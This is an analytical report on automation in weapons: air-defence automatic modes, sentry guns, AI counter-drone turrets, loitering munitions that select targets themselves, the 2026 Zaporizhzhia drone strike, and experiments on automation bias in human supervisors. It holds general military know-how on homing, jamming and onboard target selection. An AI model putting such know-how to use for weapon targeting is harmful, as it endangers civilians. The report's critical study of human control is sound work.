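In automatic mode, none of these steps requires a person. The version introduced in 1999 added a camera for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. RTX's product page, *Last line of defense*, says the camera lets operators identify targets by eye before engaging them. The same gun can therefore be fired at a slow boat after a person has identified it, and fire automatically at a fast missile.

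Governments do not always describe human control over these weapons clearly. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, quotes a 2014 British government statement that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". This may mean that British crews approve each engagement, or only that someone switches on the automatic mode before any target appears, which is a much weaker form of control.

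### How much time a person has

Automatic firing exists mainly because missiles leave people so little time. The figures in this calculation are illustrative and do not describe any particular weapon. A missile that flies at 300 m/s and comes into radar view at 20 km arrives in about 67 seconds. The crew can't use all of that time if the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the ship must launch its interceptor before the missile is within 5 km:

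time for a person = (20,000 − 5,000) / 300 − 10 = 40 seconds

Forty seconds is enough time to check a radio call or a list of flights, but if ten missiles arrive together and one person considers each in turn, that person has four seconds per missile.

| Illustrative attack | Time for one missile | Time per missile for ten |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, detected at 20 km | 40 s | 4 s |
| 600 m/s, detected at 20 km | 15 s | 1.5 s |
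| 300 m/s, detected at 10 km | 6.7 s | 0.7 s |

Halving the detection distance cuts the person's time by five-sixths, because the tracking time and the launch deadline stay the same. This matters at sea, where a missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden below the horizon until it is fairly close.

Faster computers would give operators little extra time to decide. Cutting tracking time from 10 seconds to 5 would give a person facing ten missiles 4.5 seconds for each instead of 4. More operators could share the work, but they would have to avoid sending two interceptors at one missile and none at another. A commander could also approve fire against the whole group at once and use all 40 seconds for that decision, but this would be much like switching on an automatic mode, because nobody would have checked each object separately.

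A vehicle's crew has far less time to react. A rocket fired from 100 m away at 200 m/s arrives in half a second. People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when they see a light they are expecting, so the crew has no time to judge whether to fire.

The *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) lists reported response times for several close-in systems, including 5 to 6 seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper, 4 to 5 for the German MANTIS and 4 to 6 for the Russian Pantsir-S1. Many of its figures come from manufacturers and military websites rather than published tests, but they suggest that these systems can complete the whole sequence in about the time a person takes to read a screen and ask one question.

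### What starts the firing and who can stop it

Aegis, Patriot and Trophy all deal with this shortage of time by moving human decisions earlier. They differ in how much a person can still decide once a target appears.

| System and mode | What people set beforehand | What starts the firing | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | Speed limits and safe zones | An object that passes the speed and path tests | The ship's crew |
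| Aegis, full automatic | Rules for responding to threats | A threat that matches a rule | The ship's crew |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Identification settings and launcher status | An operator's approval | The operator, who can withhold approval or abort the missile in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | Identification settings and launcher status | A track that the system classifies as a threat | The operator, who can halt the engagement or abort the missile in flight |
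| Trophy | Whether the system is on | A projectile heading for the vehicle | The vehicle's crew can switch the system off but can't realistically stop a particular shot |

The Aegis combat system links a warship's radar, computers and weapons and can track more than 100 targets, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan recalled that the US Navy needed it because older weapons could not cope with many anti-ship missiles attacking almost at once.

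Naval crews can set part of their response to a threat in advance. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US Navy specification for the manuals of ship combat systems in general, refers to "doctrine" that people enter to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. For example, a rule might be to engage any object that approaches the ship from a set direction faster than a set speed. The specification also covers manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways of matching threats to weapons.

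Aegis operators normally choose the weapon, according to NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding and maintenance command. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, but its source is a 2005 conference paper, so current practice may differ.

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, which fire missiles at aircraft, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles. The US Army manual *FM 44-15* describes separate settings for identification, which can be automatic or manual, and for engagement, which can be automatic or semi-automatic. An operator might therefore be in the loop for firing, approving every shot, while relying on the computer to identify the target.

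Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that an engineer told him the logic of Patriot's automatic engagement mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could hit little else by mistake at that altitude, and commanders would have accepted a high risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where classification mistakes are much more likely.

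When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired ballistic missiles that arrived too fast for people to control each engagement. Hawley criticises the mode as mostly "all-or-none", because operators have few chances to influence an engagement once it is under way.

Launcher status adds another condition. Let r = 1 when a launcher is ready and 0 when it is on standby. With a and v as before (a for the policy's decision to fire, v for a human veto), the automatic mode fires when:

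a × r × (1 − v) = 1

If the system already has a target and nobody vetoes the shot, changing the readiness setting r from 0 to 1 fires the missile. An order to "get ready" then has the same effect as an order to shoot. A Patriot unit shot down a US Navy jet this way in 2003.

Trophy is an Israeli active protection system, a weapon that shoots at rockets and missiles before they hit the vehicle carrying it. Its sensors measure a projectile's speed and path, much as Phalanx's do, and a launcher fires a countermeasure at the right moment. SIPRI examined 17 active protection systems and found that all were designed to complete this sequence without human input.

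Reaction time largely determines what such a system can stop. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 m away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile fired from within 10 m. On an uncrewed vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. This leaves the vehicle exposed but prevents Trophy from firing when nobody can switch it off.

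### Sentry guns

A sentry gun uses a similar sequence against people. SIPRI identified three models, two from South Korea and one from Israel. They detect people mainly by heat and movement. None can tell a civilian from a soldier, although South Korea's SGR-A1 can reportedly recognise arms raised in surrender.

The SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech reportedly alert an operator, who decides whether to fire. However, some accounts of the SGR-A1 describe an automatic firing mode, but its manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that the gun could not fire automatically.

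DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II gun to complete every step by itself, including a spoken warning. Prospective customers worried that it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added safeguards and offered three modes, with a person in, on or out of the loop. The company says that all its users have chosen the in-the-loop mode, in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. They chose it even though a gun that guards a fence, like a ship's gun, has a fixed location and a supervising crew. But the restriction is a setting that a later owner or a commander under attack could change.

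### Why defensive weapons seem easier to control

Even some campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons have treated air defences as a lesser problem. *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes a 2020 document in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots says that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "target munitions rather than people" in "relatively controlled environments" and allow a human override. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that early systems such as Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. US policy exempts some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The usual reasons for treating these weapons differently are their fixed location, narrow target signature, short periods of activation and supervising crew.

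A weapon that protects one base covers a fixed area, so its crew can learn what normally flies nearby. A ship moves, but its defensive weapons fire only at objects that approach it. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) describes the sea and air as generally less complex settings than land. This advantage shrinks when airliners and friendly jets use the same airspace, as they did in 1988 when the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker. A tank with the Trophy active protection system takes its defended area with it, possibly into a crowded street. SIPRI lists danger to civilians and friendly troops among the US military's early concerns about active protection, although Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014.

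The narrow target signature works well against fast missiles, because few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at 300 m/s. Cheap drones are much harder to separate from harmless traffic. If the software ignores anything slower than 100 m/s, it will ignore a drone flying at 50 m/s. If the crew lowers the limit to 40 m/s to include the drone, the software will no longer rule out many helicopters and light aircraft. A small drone at 15 m/s flies at about the speed of a bird, so a limit low enough to include it would exclude very little.

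Combat reports suggest that Russia's Pantsir air defence systems are vulnerable to drones. The *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* cites media reports that drone attacks destroyed up to nine of them in Libya in May 2020 alone. Those losses do not prove that the software failed, since some of the systems may have been switched off or on the move. But Russia has since developed a new version that it says is better against slow, small drones.

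Activating a defensive weapon only for short periods reduces the expected number of mistakes, as a timer does for a weapon that searches for vehicles. But drones can arrive on any night and in large numbers, which pushes commanders to keep the weapon on continuously. Drones also use up the defender's ammunition. At 2 seconds of fire per target, a full Phalanx magazine lasts for about ten targets, and the crew must then reload even if those targets were cheap decoys rather than expensive missiles.

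A supervising crew can correct a mistake only if it has time to notice it. Work (2021), a former US deputy defence secretary, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Aegis and Patriot can return quickly to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. He also points out that the automatic modes exist for raids that would overwhelm human operators.

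A quick return to human control is valuable when a commander knows in advance that friendly aircraft are coming, but much less useful when there are 4 seconds per missile. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that at such speeds even a system that needs approval can in practice leave its operator only a brief chance to veto. Together, the four reasons strongly support automatic fire at fast missiles over open sea, but only weakly support it at slow drones near an airport.

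### What AI has added against drones

AI's clearest contribution to defensive weapons so far is helping to identify drones by their appearance. Speed and path identify drones poorly, so designers have turned to detectors trained on images, which can help tell a drone from a bird or a light aircraft. The older tests of speed and path were not designed to make that distinction.

In 2024 the US Department of Defense tested Bullfrog, a machine gun on a rotating mount that uses a camera and AI software to find and follow drones. In May 2025 Ukraine unveiled Sky Sentinel, an AI-controlled machine-gun turret that also uses radar. It had reportedly shot down a Shahed, a type of long-range attack drone, without human input. The turret is attractive because of its low price. Each one costs about $150,000, and a small town would reportedly need 10 to 30 of them, or $1.5 million to $4.5 million in total,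 while a single modern Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million.

There is little public evidence of Sky Sentinel's reliability. One reported success gives no rate of misses or false alarms, and supporters were raising money for more turrets at the time. Camera detectors also have known limits. In experiments by Pouladi and colleagues, artificial fog caused a drone tracker to fail almost completely, though radar would help a turret that has both radar and cameras.

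Birds also greatly outnumber drones, so most of a turret's alarms may be false even if its detector seldom mistakes a bird for a drone. Firing at birds over empty fields mostly wastes ammunition, but over a town, bullets that miss could fall on people or buildings.

Much of the rest can still run on fixed rules. A computer doesn't need a learned model to calculate how far ahead of a target to aim, to rank objects by time until impact or to keep a gun from firing towards a protected area. Like a geofence, the last of these rules limits where a detector's mistake can lead to firing, but it doesn't correct the mistake.

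Claims about AI in larger air defence systems are harder to assess. Russian media reported in 2020 that Pantsir units had received software that assesses each target's location and danger and selects the best tactic. The reports relied on unnamed military sources, and the software they describe could be a fixed scoring formula. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, head of the US Missile Defense Agency, said many weapons from 15 to 20 years earlier already contained AI. By that definition, much of what companies now sell as new has been in service for decades.

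In *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system*, Ponsford (2018) expected most near-term gains for ships to come from better processing of existing data rather than from new sensors or weapons. Data-processing software could improve the picture a crew sees without firing anything itself. In the time-budget example, a system that combined several sensors and reliably recognised a missile 5 km farther away would give a person 17 more seconds, so AI can also help keep people involved.

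Political pressure currently favours speed. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports that the US defence secretary told officials in a memo of 5 November to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo concerns approvals for buying and using such weapons, not automatic fire, but a commander who has to account for every delay has one more reason to choose a mode that fires without waiting for a person.

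## Attack drones that select or finish an attack on their own

Attack drones fly out towards their targets, often over places where soldiers and civilians are close together. The usual reasons for trusting automatic defences, such as a ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching the ship, therefore mostly don't apply to them. Many attack drones are *loitering munitions*, which carry a warhead and can circle over an area before they dive at a target and explode. Journalists and manufacturers call many of them "autonomous", whether they steer themselves for the last few seconds or search for a target for half an hour.

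### What a person selects

All of these drones have self-actuation, but they differ in how much a person decides beforehand.

| Arrangement | What a person selects | What the drone does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Target lock | One object, seen on a screen | Follows the object and steers into it, even if the radio link fails |
| Assigned site | A small area and one or more classes of target | Selects an object of the right class at the site |
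| Wide search | A large area and one or more classes of target | Searches the area and selects an object, with no link to a person |

Soldiers call a target lock "last-mile autonomy". According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russia and Ukraine both use it routinely. Under the US directive, such a drone would generally count as semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the target. When a drone is sent to an assigned site or searches a wide area, software selects the object to attack, so the drone generally meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

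An assigned site differs from a wide search only in the size of the area. A drone that may attack anything within 100 m of a point has about 0.03 km² to search. With a radius of 5 km, it has about 79 km², or 2,500 times as much. The size matters because, as with a geofence, a smaller area is far easier to check beforehand.

Neither a drone's radio link nor its onboard AI is a reliable guide to which arrangement it uses. An operator can steer a drone without radio through a long glass fibre, and a drone with no link at all may fly to stored coordinates without selecting a target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

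### How homing works

Terminal guidance is onboard steering during the last part of a weapon's flight. It often relies on homing, a feedback loop that measures the target's position in the sensor's view. Suppose the camera in a drone's nose shows a truck to the left of where it should be. The software measures the difference, turns the drone left and repeats the process with each new picture until impact. This simple form of the loop needs neither the truck's map coordinates nor its distance. Missiles of the 1950s homed on the heat of aircraft engines in a similar way, without AI.

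A drone that always points straight at a moving truck ends up chasing it from behind. Many homing missiles instead turn until the direction to the target stops changing, which puts them on a collision course. Sailors use the same principle to avoid collisions. If another ship gets closer but stays in the same direction, the two ships will collide unless one turns.

AI mainly improves the measurement. Early heat-seeking missiles needed a target much hotter than its background, whereas learned software can follow an ordinary truck across a field. It can also lose the truck behind trees and start following a different one that comes out the other side. If the link is working, the operator may notice the mistake and break off the attack.

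Homing also does not detect obstacles. A wall or cable can lie in the path of the drone's wing even when the target is exactly where it should be in the picture. To avoid the obstacle, the drone needs a separate measurement and a rule for leaving the direct path.

### Radar-seeking drones

Drones that search a wide area for targets are older than modern AI. In the 1980s Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Before launch, its crew sets a search area and the kinds of radar signal to attack. The drone flies to the area and circles until its receiver picks up a matching signal, then it homes in on the source and explodes. No person chooses which radar it attacks, so the Harpy fits both the American and the ICRC definitions of an autonomous weapon, although it needs no learned model.

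The Harpy's target signature is unusually narrow. Few civilian objects transmit anything like the signal of an air-defence radar, so the drone is very unlikely to mistake a bus for a target. But its receiver measures only the signal, so it cannot detect whether the radar is in an empty field or beside a hospital. The later Harop added a camera and a link to an operator, who can select the target or call off the attack.

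Most other targets do not transmit such a signal. A drone searching for trucks or fuel tanks has to recognise them by appearance, which makes mistakes more likely.

### Why jamming favoured onboard guidance

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers by live video, so the drone needs a radio link in both directions. A jammer can disrupt this link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The link often fails near the target, partly because troops place jammers close to what they want to protect, and partly because the ground blocks the signal when the drone descends.

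Losing the link near the target can ruin the attack. If a drone loses its link 500 m from a truck and flies at 25 m/s, it needs another 20 seconds to cover that distance. A truck travelling at 10 m/s moves 200 m in that time. A drone that held its last course would miss, but one with a target lock can follow the truck and finish the attack.

Jamming was also cheap. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes it as one of the main equalisers of the war, because it let defenders disable cheap drones without using expensive interceptors. Russia responded with fibre-optic and autonomous drones. Russia jammed Ukraine's drones too, and Ukraine's government set out to put machine vision on all its front-line drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister who later ran the defence ministry, gave the aim as "100%" in Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo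 Fedorov*.

Jamming alone does not explain why an attacker would let software select the target, because a fibre-optic drone keeps its operator in control until impact, and a target lock needs the link only until the operator has selected something. Letting software choose is more attractive when the target is too far away for a dependable link, or when the attacker wants to give no warning. Ukrainian troops carry detectors that pick up drones' radio signals. After the AI version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone, appeared, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that "a UAV detector no longer saves you" (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*).

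The danger to drone crews is another reason for autonomy. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov responded to reports that a Russian unit called Rubicon was hunting Ukrainian operators. He wanted operators to be able to work from any city in the country, with autonomy as a later stage. Operating from hundreds of kilometres away makes a good link to the drone more important.

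### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

In the best public comparison, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drone strikes are "three to four times more likely to succeed" with autonomous navigation. Because no success rate can exceed 100%, a fourfold gain is possible only if at most 25% of strikes succeed without the software, and a threefold gain only if at most a third do. If, for example, one strike in five succeeds without it, a unit uses an average of five drones per success. Tripling that rate to 60% would lower the average to about 1.7 drones, and quadrupling it to 80% would lower it to about 1.3.

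This would be a very large saving, but it depends on conditions being bad already. If a skilled pilot with a clear signal hits half the time, software can at most double the rate. The figure also covers navigation in general, so it does not isolate the effect of homing in the last few hundred metres. A fair trial would have the same crews attack the same kinds of target under the same jamming, with and without the software. Figures from the front can reflect other differences, since the units that receive the best drones may also have the best pilots.

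CSIS also reports that drones can now recognise a target from an average of 1 km away in combat, up from 300 m, and from up to 2 km in ideal conditions. It credits AI with countering decoys and camouflage, but adds that the models need constant updates. The updates are probably essential, given how much unfamiliar camouflage hampered the detector that Stein and colleagues tested.

There appear to be no public hit rates for 2026, only counts of successful strikes. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, according to Hindustan Times. Reliability could have improved, stayed the same or fallen over that period, depending on how many strikes were attempted.

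| Invented example | Launches | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| September, more reliable | 1,250 | 1,000 | 80% |
| September, equally reliable | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| September, less reliable | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

The ministry also tested drones that month. To pass, each had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. That is a demanding standard for a cheap drone, but passing does not show how often the drone would hit a vehicle in combat.

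### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, south-eastern Ukraine. In the first account, Pryamiy's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, the regional governor reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

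The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Hindustan Times summarise. In this account, operators launched a group of about six Molniya drones towards the station, which is 14 km from the front line. The drones had no link back to the operators and could stay on course by comparing the view from a camera with stored pictures of the terrain. As one drone approached, its software selected an object to hit, probably the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a nearby building, struck the wall and exploded near people sheltering there.

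Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators reached these conclusions after examining wreckage from several Molniya drones. Reporters saw two that had failed to explode and photographed the computer inside each. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, confirmed from the photographs that it was a Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that developers use for robotics and computer vision. The memory was not encrypted, so the specialists could read it.

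| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna and no radio signals | Nobody steered the drone by radio | It may have flown to fixed coordinates |
| A camera and a Jetson Orin | The drone could process images on board | The computer may have served only for navigation |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | The drone could find its way by camera | How it selected a target |
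| Code for recognising and attacking certain objects | The software could select a target by its class | Whether it did so on 6 July, and which object it selected |

*Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, explicitly makes the point about the missing antenna. The computer is also weak evidence, because Ukraine has found the same model in a Russian cruise missile. The code is by far the most important evidence, but the people who described its contents were on the Ukrainian side. Their account may still be right, and an independent laboratory could check much of it if it had a copy of the code.

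It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials said the readable computer came from "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", but that the New York Times showed no wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians. According to Rzeczpospolita, the two drones the reporters saw came from earlier attacks. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, a Greek report, says that investigators recovered computers at the petrol station and other sites. If the code did not come from the fatal drone, the case depends partly on that drone's resemblance to others of the same type.

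This resemblance is fairly strong evidence, because the drones flew together and Ukraine had found similar ones before. But the software may not have been the same in all of them, particularly if Russia was still experimenting. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones around the city since May. Levytska's article of 3 July reported "mass deployment" of an autonomous Molniya, but its background section described fully autonomous navigation and attack as possible in the near future.

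Experts described the strike with different degrees of caution. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, said, "Machines are making decisions to strike." Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to follow particular objects. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, but Rzeczpospolita reported that she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed. The public evidence supports little more than the claim that the drone probably selected its own target.

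Russia is also testing such software on another drone, the V2U, according to Rzeczpospolita. Ukraine's military intelligence agency had said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Neither that description nor a wreck with a camera and a capable computer shows how often the drone has attacked that way.

### Who chose the target

Even if every detail of the Ukrainian account is right, people made most of the choice. The operators sent the drone to a petrol station, and the software appears to have selected only one object there. The attack came during a wider campaign. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure almost 70 across Ukraine* (2026) reported on 28 July that Russia was continuing to attack petrol stations across the country, including one in the north that it hit with a different type of drone.

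The drone's classification depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, the software only chose where to hit it, which is close to ordinary terminal guidance. If it was a propane tank, the software selected the target from a class of objects, and the drone was an autonomous weapon. Hindustan Times takes the second view and writes that the operators had designated no target. Meduza calls the station a "specific target" and the tanks the "final target", which fits either view.

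The drone's behaviour at an empty site would help to decide between them. If it had found no tanks and hit the station's coordinates anyway, the people who entered the coordinates would effectively have selected the target. If it had flown on and attacked a tank at a school or a house half a kilometre away, its operators would have known much less about what they were attacking. The public accounts do not establish what it would have done.

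### The collision with the building

The three people died because the drone hit a wall, which is a different failure from selecting the wrong object. The detector may have worked as designed. The drone may have failed to detect the building, misjudged its own position or turned too late. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. At 25 m/s and a bank of 45 degrees, its turning radius is about 64 m, so it needs at least that much space to turn away from a wall straight ahead.

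A better detector would therefore probably not have saved the victims. Better obstacle avoidance might have, but the drone would then have continued towards propane tanks at a petrol station with cars parked nearby, where the explosion could have been worse. Piloted drones hit the wrong building too. The strike is strong evidence that these drones can kill people whom nobody selected, but we can learn little from it about how often software selects the wrong target.

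If the drone had been linked to a pilot, the pilot might have noticed the building, or the people beside it, on the video in time to turn away. But a pilot with orders to attack a petrol station probably would not have turned away for the sake of the people.

### Ukraine's tests of autonomous attack

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, has claimed that drones killed soldiers in an earlier test. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that the test had taken place two years before. Kokhanovskyi made the claim at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy.

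Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, gives his account. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which they were to attack anything their software recognised in a set area. They sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. This was a wide search in the sense used above, and it left much more of the choice to software than the attack on the petrol station did.

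The evidence that the drones killed anyone is weak. A Ukrainian unit later sent piloted drones to look at the area, and they found what Kokhanovskyi described as a couple of soldiers and one truck. No video shows the attack. The area was under constant shelling, so other weapons could have killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck, perhaps before the test began. Pictures of the area taken just before the launch would have helped to rule this out.

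Kokhanovskyi, whose company supplied the technology, did not oversee the test himself, as HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* notes. He was also vague about the date, placing the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but the best-known one around Bakhmut took place in 2023, three years before he spoke. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026), which draws on an Ars Technica report, qualifies the claim with "if true" and notes that nobody knows how well the drones performed compared with piloted ones. Glavcom nevertheless refers to "confirmed" victims. The test itself is plausible, since its separate parts all existed by then, but the claim that it killed soldiers remains unproven.

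An older claim, from a 2021 United Nations report, has even less support. The report suggested that Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopters might have attacked people autonomously in Libya in 2020, but Glavcom notes that nobody had confirmed any deaths from them. Whether any of these cases was the "first" also depends on the definition, because long before drones carried cameras and detectors, mines and homing torpedoes had killed people whom nobody individually selected.

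Kokhanovskyi said his test remained a single experiment because Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Participants at the same event explained that a person must help identify and confirm the target. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of a Ukrainian drone regiment that had no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator involved. But Kokhanovskyi said officials were already discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban.

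Ukraine has since tested this kind of autonomy again. Meduza reports that Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, described trials in Russian-occupied Crimea of AI systems that select targets independently. Nobody had reported any deaths from those attacks by late August. In September the ministry said that a human makes the decision to use the technology. That description covers both a pilot who approves an attack on a particular vehicle and an officer who launches ten drones into an area and lets them select their own targets.

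## What a human supervisor can and cannot correct

An officer who launches drones that accept no further orders cannot correct them. Many other combat systems have a supervisor who can stop or override them, and armed forces often present that supervisor as the safeguard against the system's mistakes. How well this safeguard works depends on what the supervisor can see, understand and do in the time available.

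### What an override needs

To stop a wrong attack, a supervisor has to notice the error, judge correctly that the attack should stop, and act before the weapon takes effect. Suppose a supervisor notices 80% of a system's errors, judges 70% of those correctly, and acts in time in half of the remaining cases. The figures are invented, but none of them looks absurd for a fast weapon:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

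This supervisor stops only 28% of the wrong attacks. The other 72% go ahead, even though the stop button itself never fails.

Improving only one step has a limited effect. A display that made every error obvious would raise the result from 28% to 35%, because the supervisor would still misjudge some errors and run out of time on others. Unlimited time would raise it to 56%. A second supervisor would raise it to 48% if the two people's failures were independent (1 − 0.72²), but supervisors with the same training who watch the same screen tend to miss the same errors.

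The three steps also affect one another. A ship's operator with four seconds per missile will probably notice less and make worse judgments than one with 40, so a shortage of time lowers all three figures.

### Why supervisors miss or misjudge errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can make a person follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

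More accurate machines can make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If a system makes one error in 1,000 decisions and a supervisor sees 50 decisions a day, an error comes up about once every 20 days, and checking the system on the other days turns out to have been unnecessary.

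The more accurate system may still be safer overall. If a system makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches half of them, five remain. If a better system makes one error and its supervisor has only a 10% chance of catching it, 0.9 remain on average. But the supervisor contributes much less in the second case, so an armed force that counts on having both an accurate machine and an alert human probably overestimates how safe the combination is.

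A supervisor can also lose situation awareness, the understanding of what is happening nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes how this problem grew in the US Army's Patriot air defence system. As engineers automated more of the system, the crew went from operating it to supervising it. The crew had to handle whatever the software could not, but the designers paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them.

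Skills decay without practice. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". A supervisor in that position may notice that something is odd but be unable to work out what it is.

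Supervisors can also trust a system too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. A supervisor who distrusts a good system will stop correct attacks, ignore real warnings or switch the system off. The developers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system feared that pilots would switch it off.

### Experiments on trust in AI advice

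*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The participants were about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

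After each answer, participants usually received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and had to keep their first answer.

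People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence caused by a little knowledge.

These figures measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they made errors. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so taking advice from a well-tested source was often sensible. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers less often after AI advice (18%) than people who got every practice round wrong (over 25%).

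Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated error rate was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

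Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. This figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the figure implies that they rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe unless the count includes rounds in which their first answer was already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the advice from confidence in one's first answer.

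The result for wrong advice is more convincing, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The academy selects its cadets, and the public took the test three years earlier, in 2022. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%, although the model adjusted for this. They were students answering a survey in safety. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, which matter a great deal for someone supervising a weapon that fires by itself.

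The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was described as well tested, but the description hardly affected how often members of the public changed theirs. In combat, giving more weight to a system described as well tested protects people only if the description is true.

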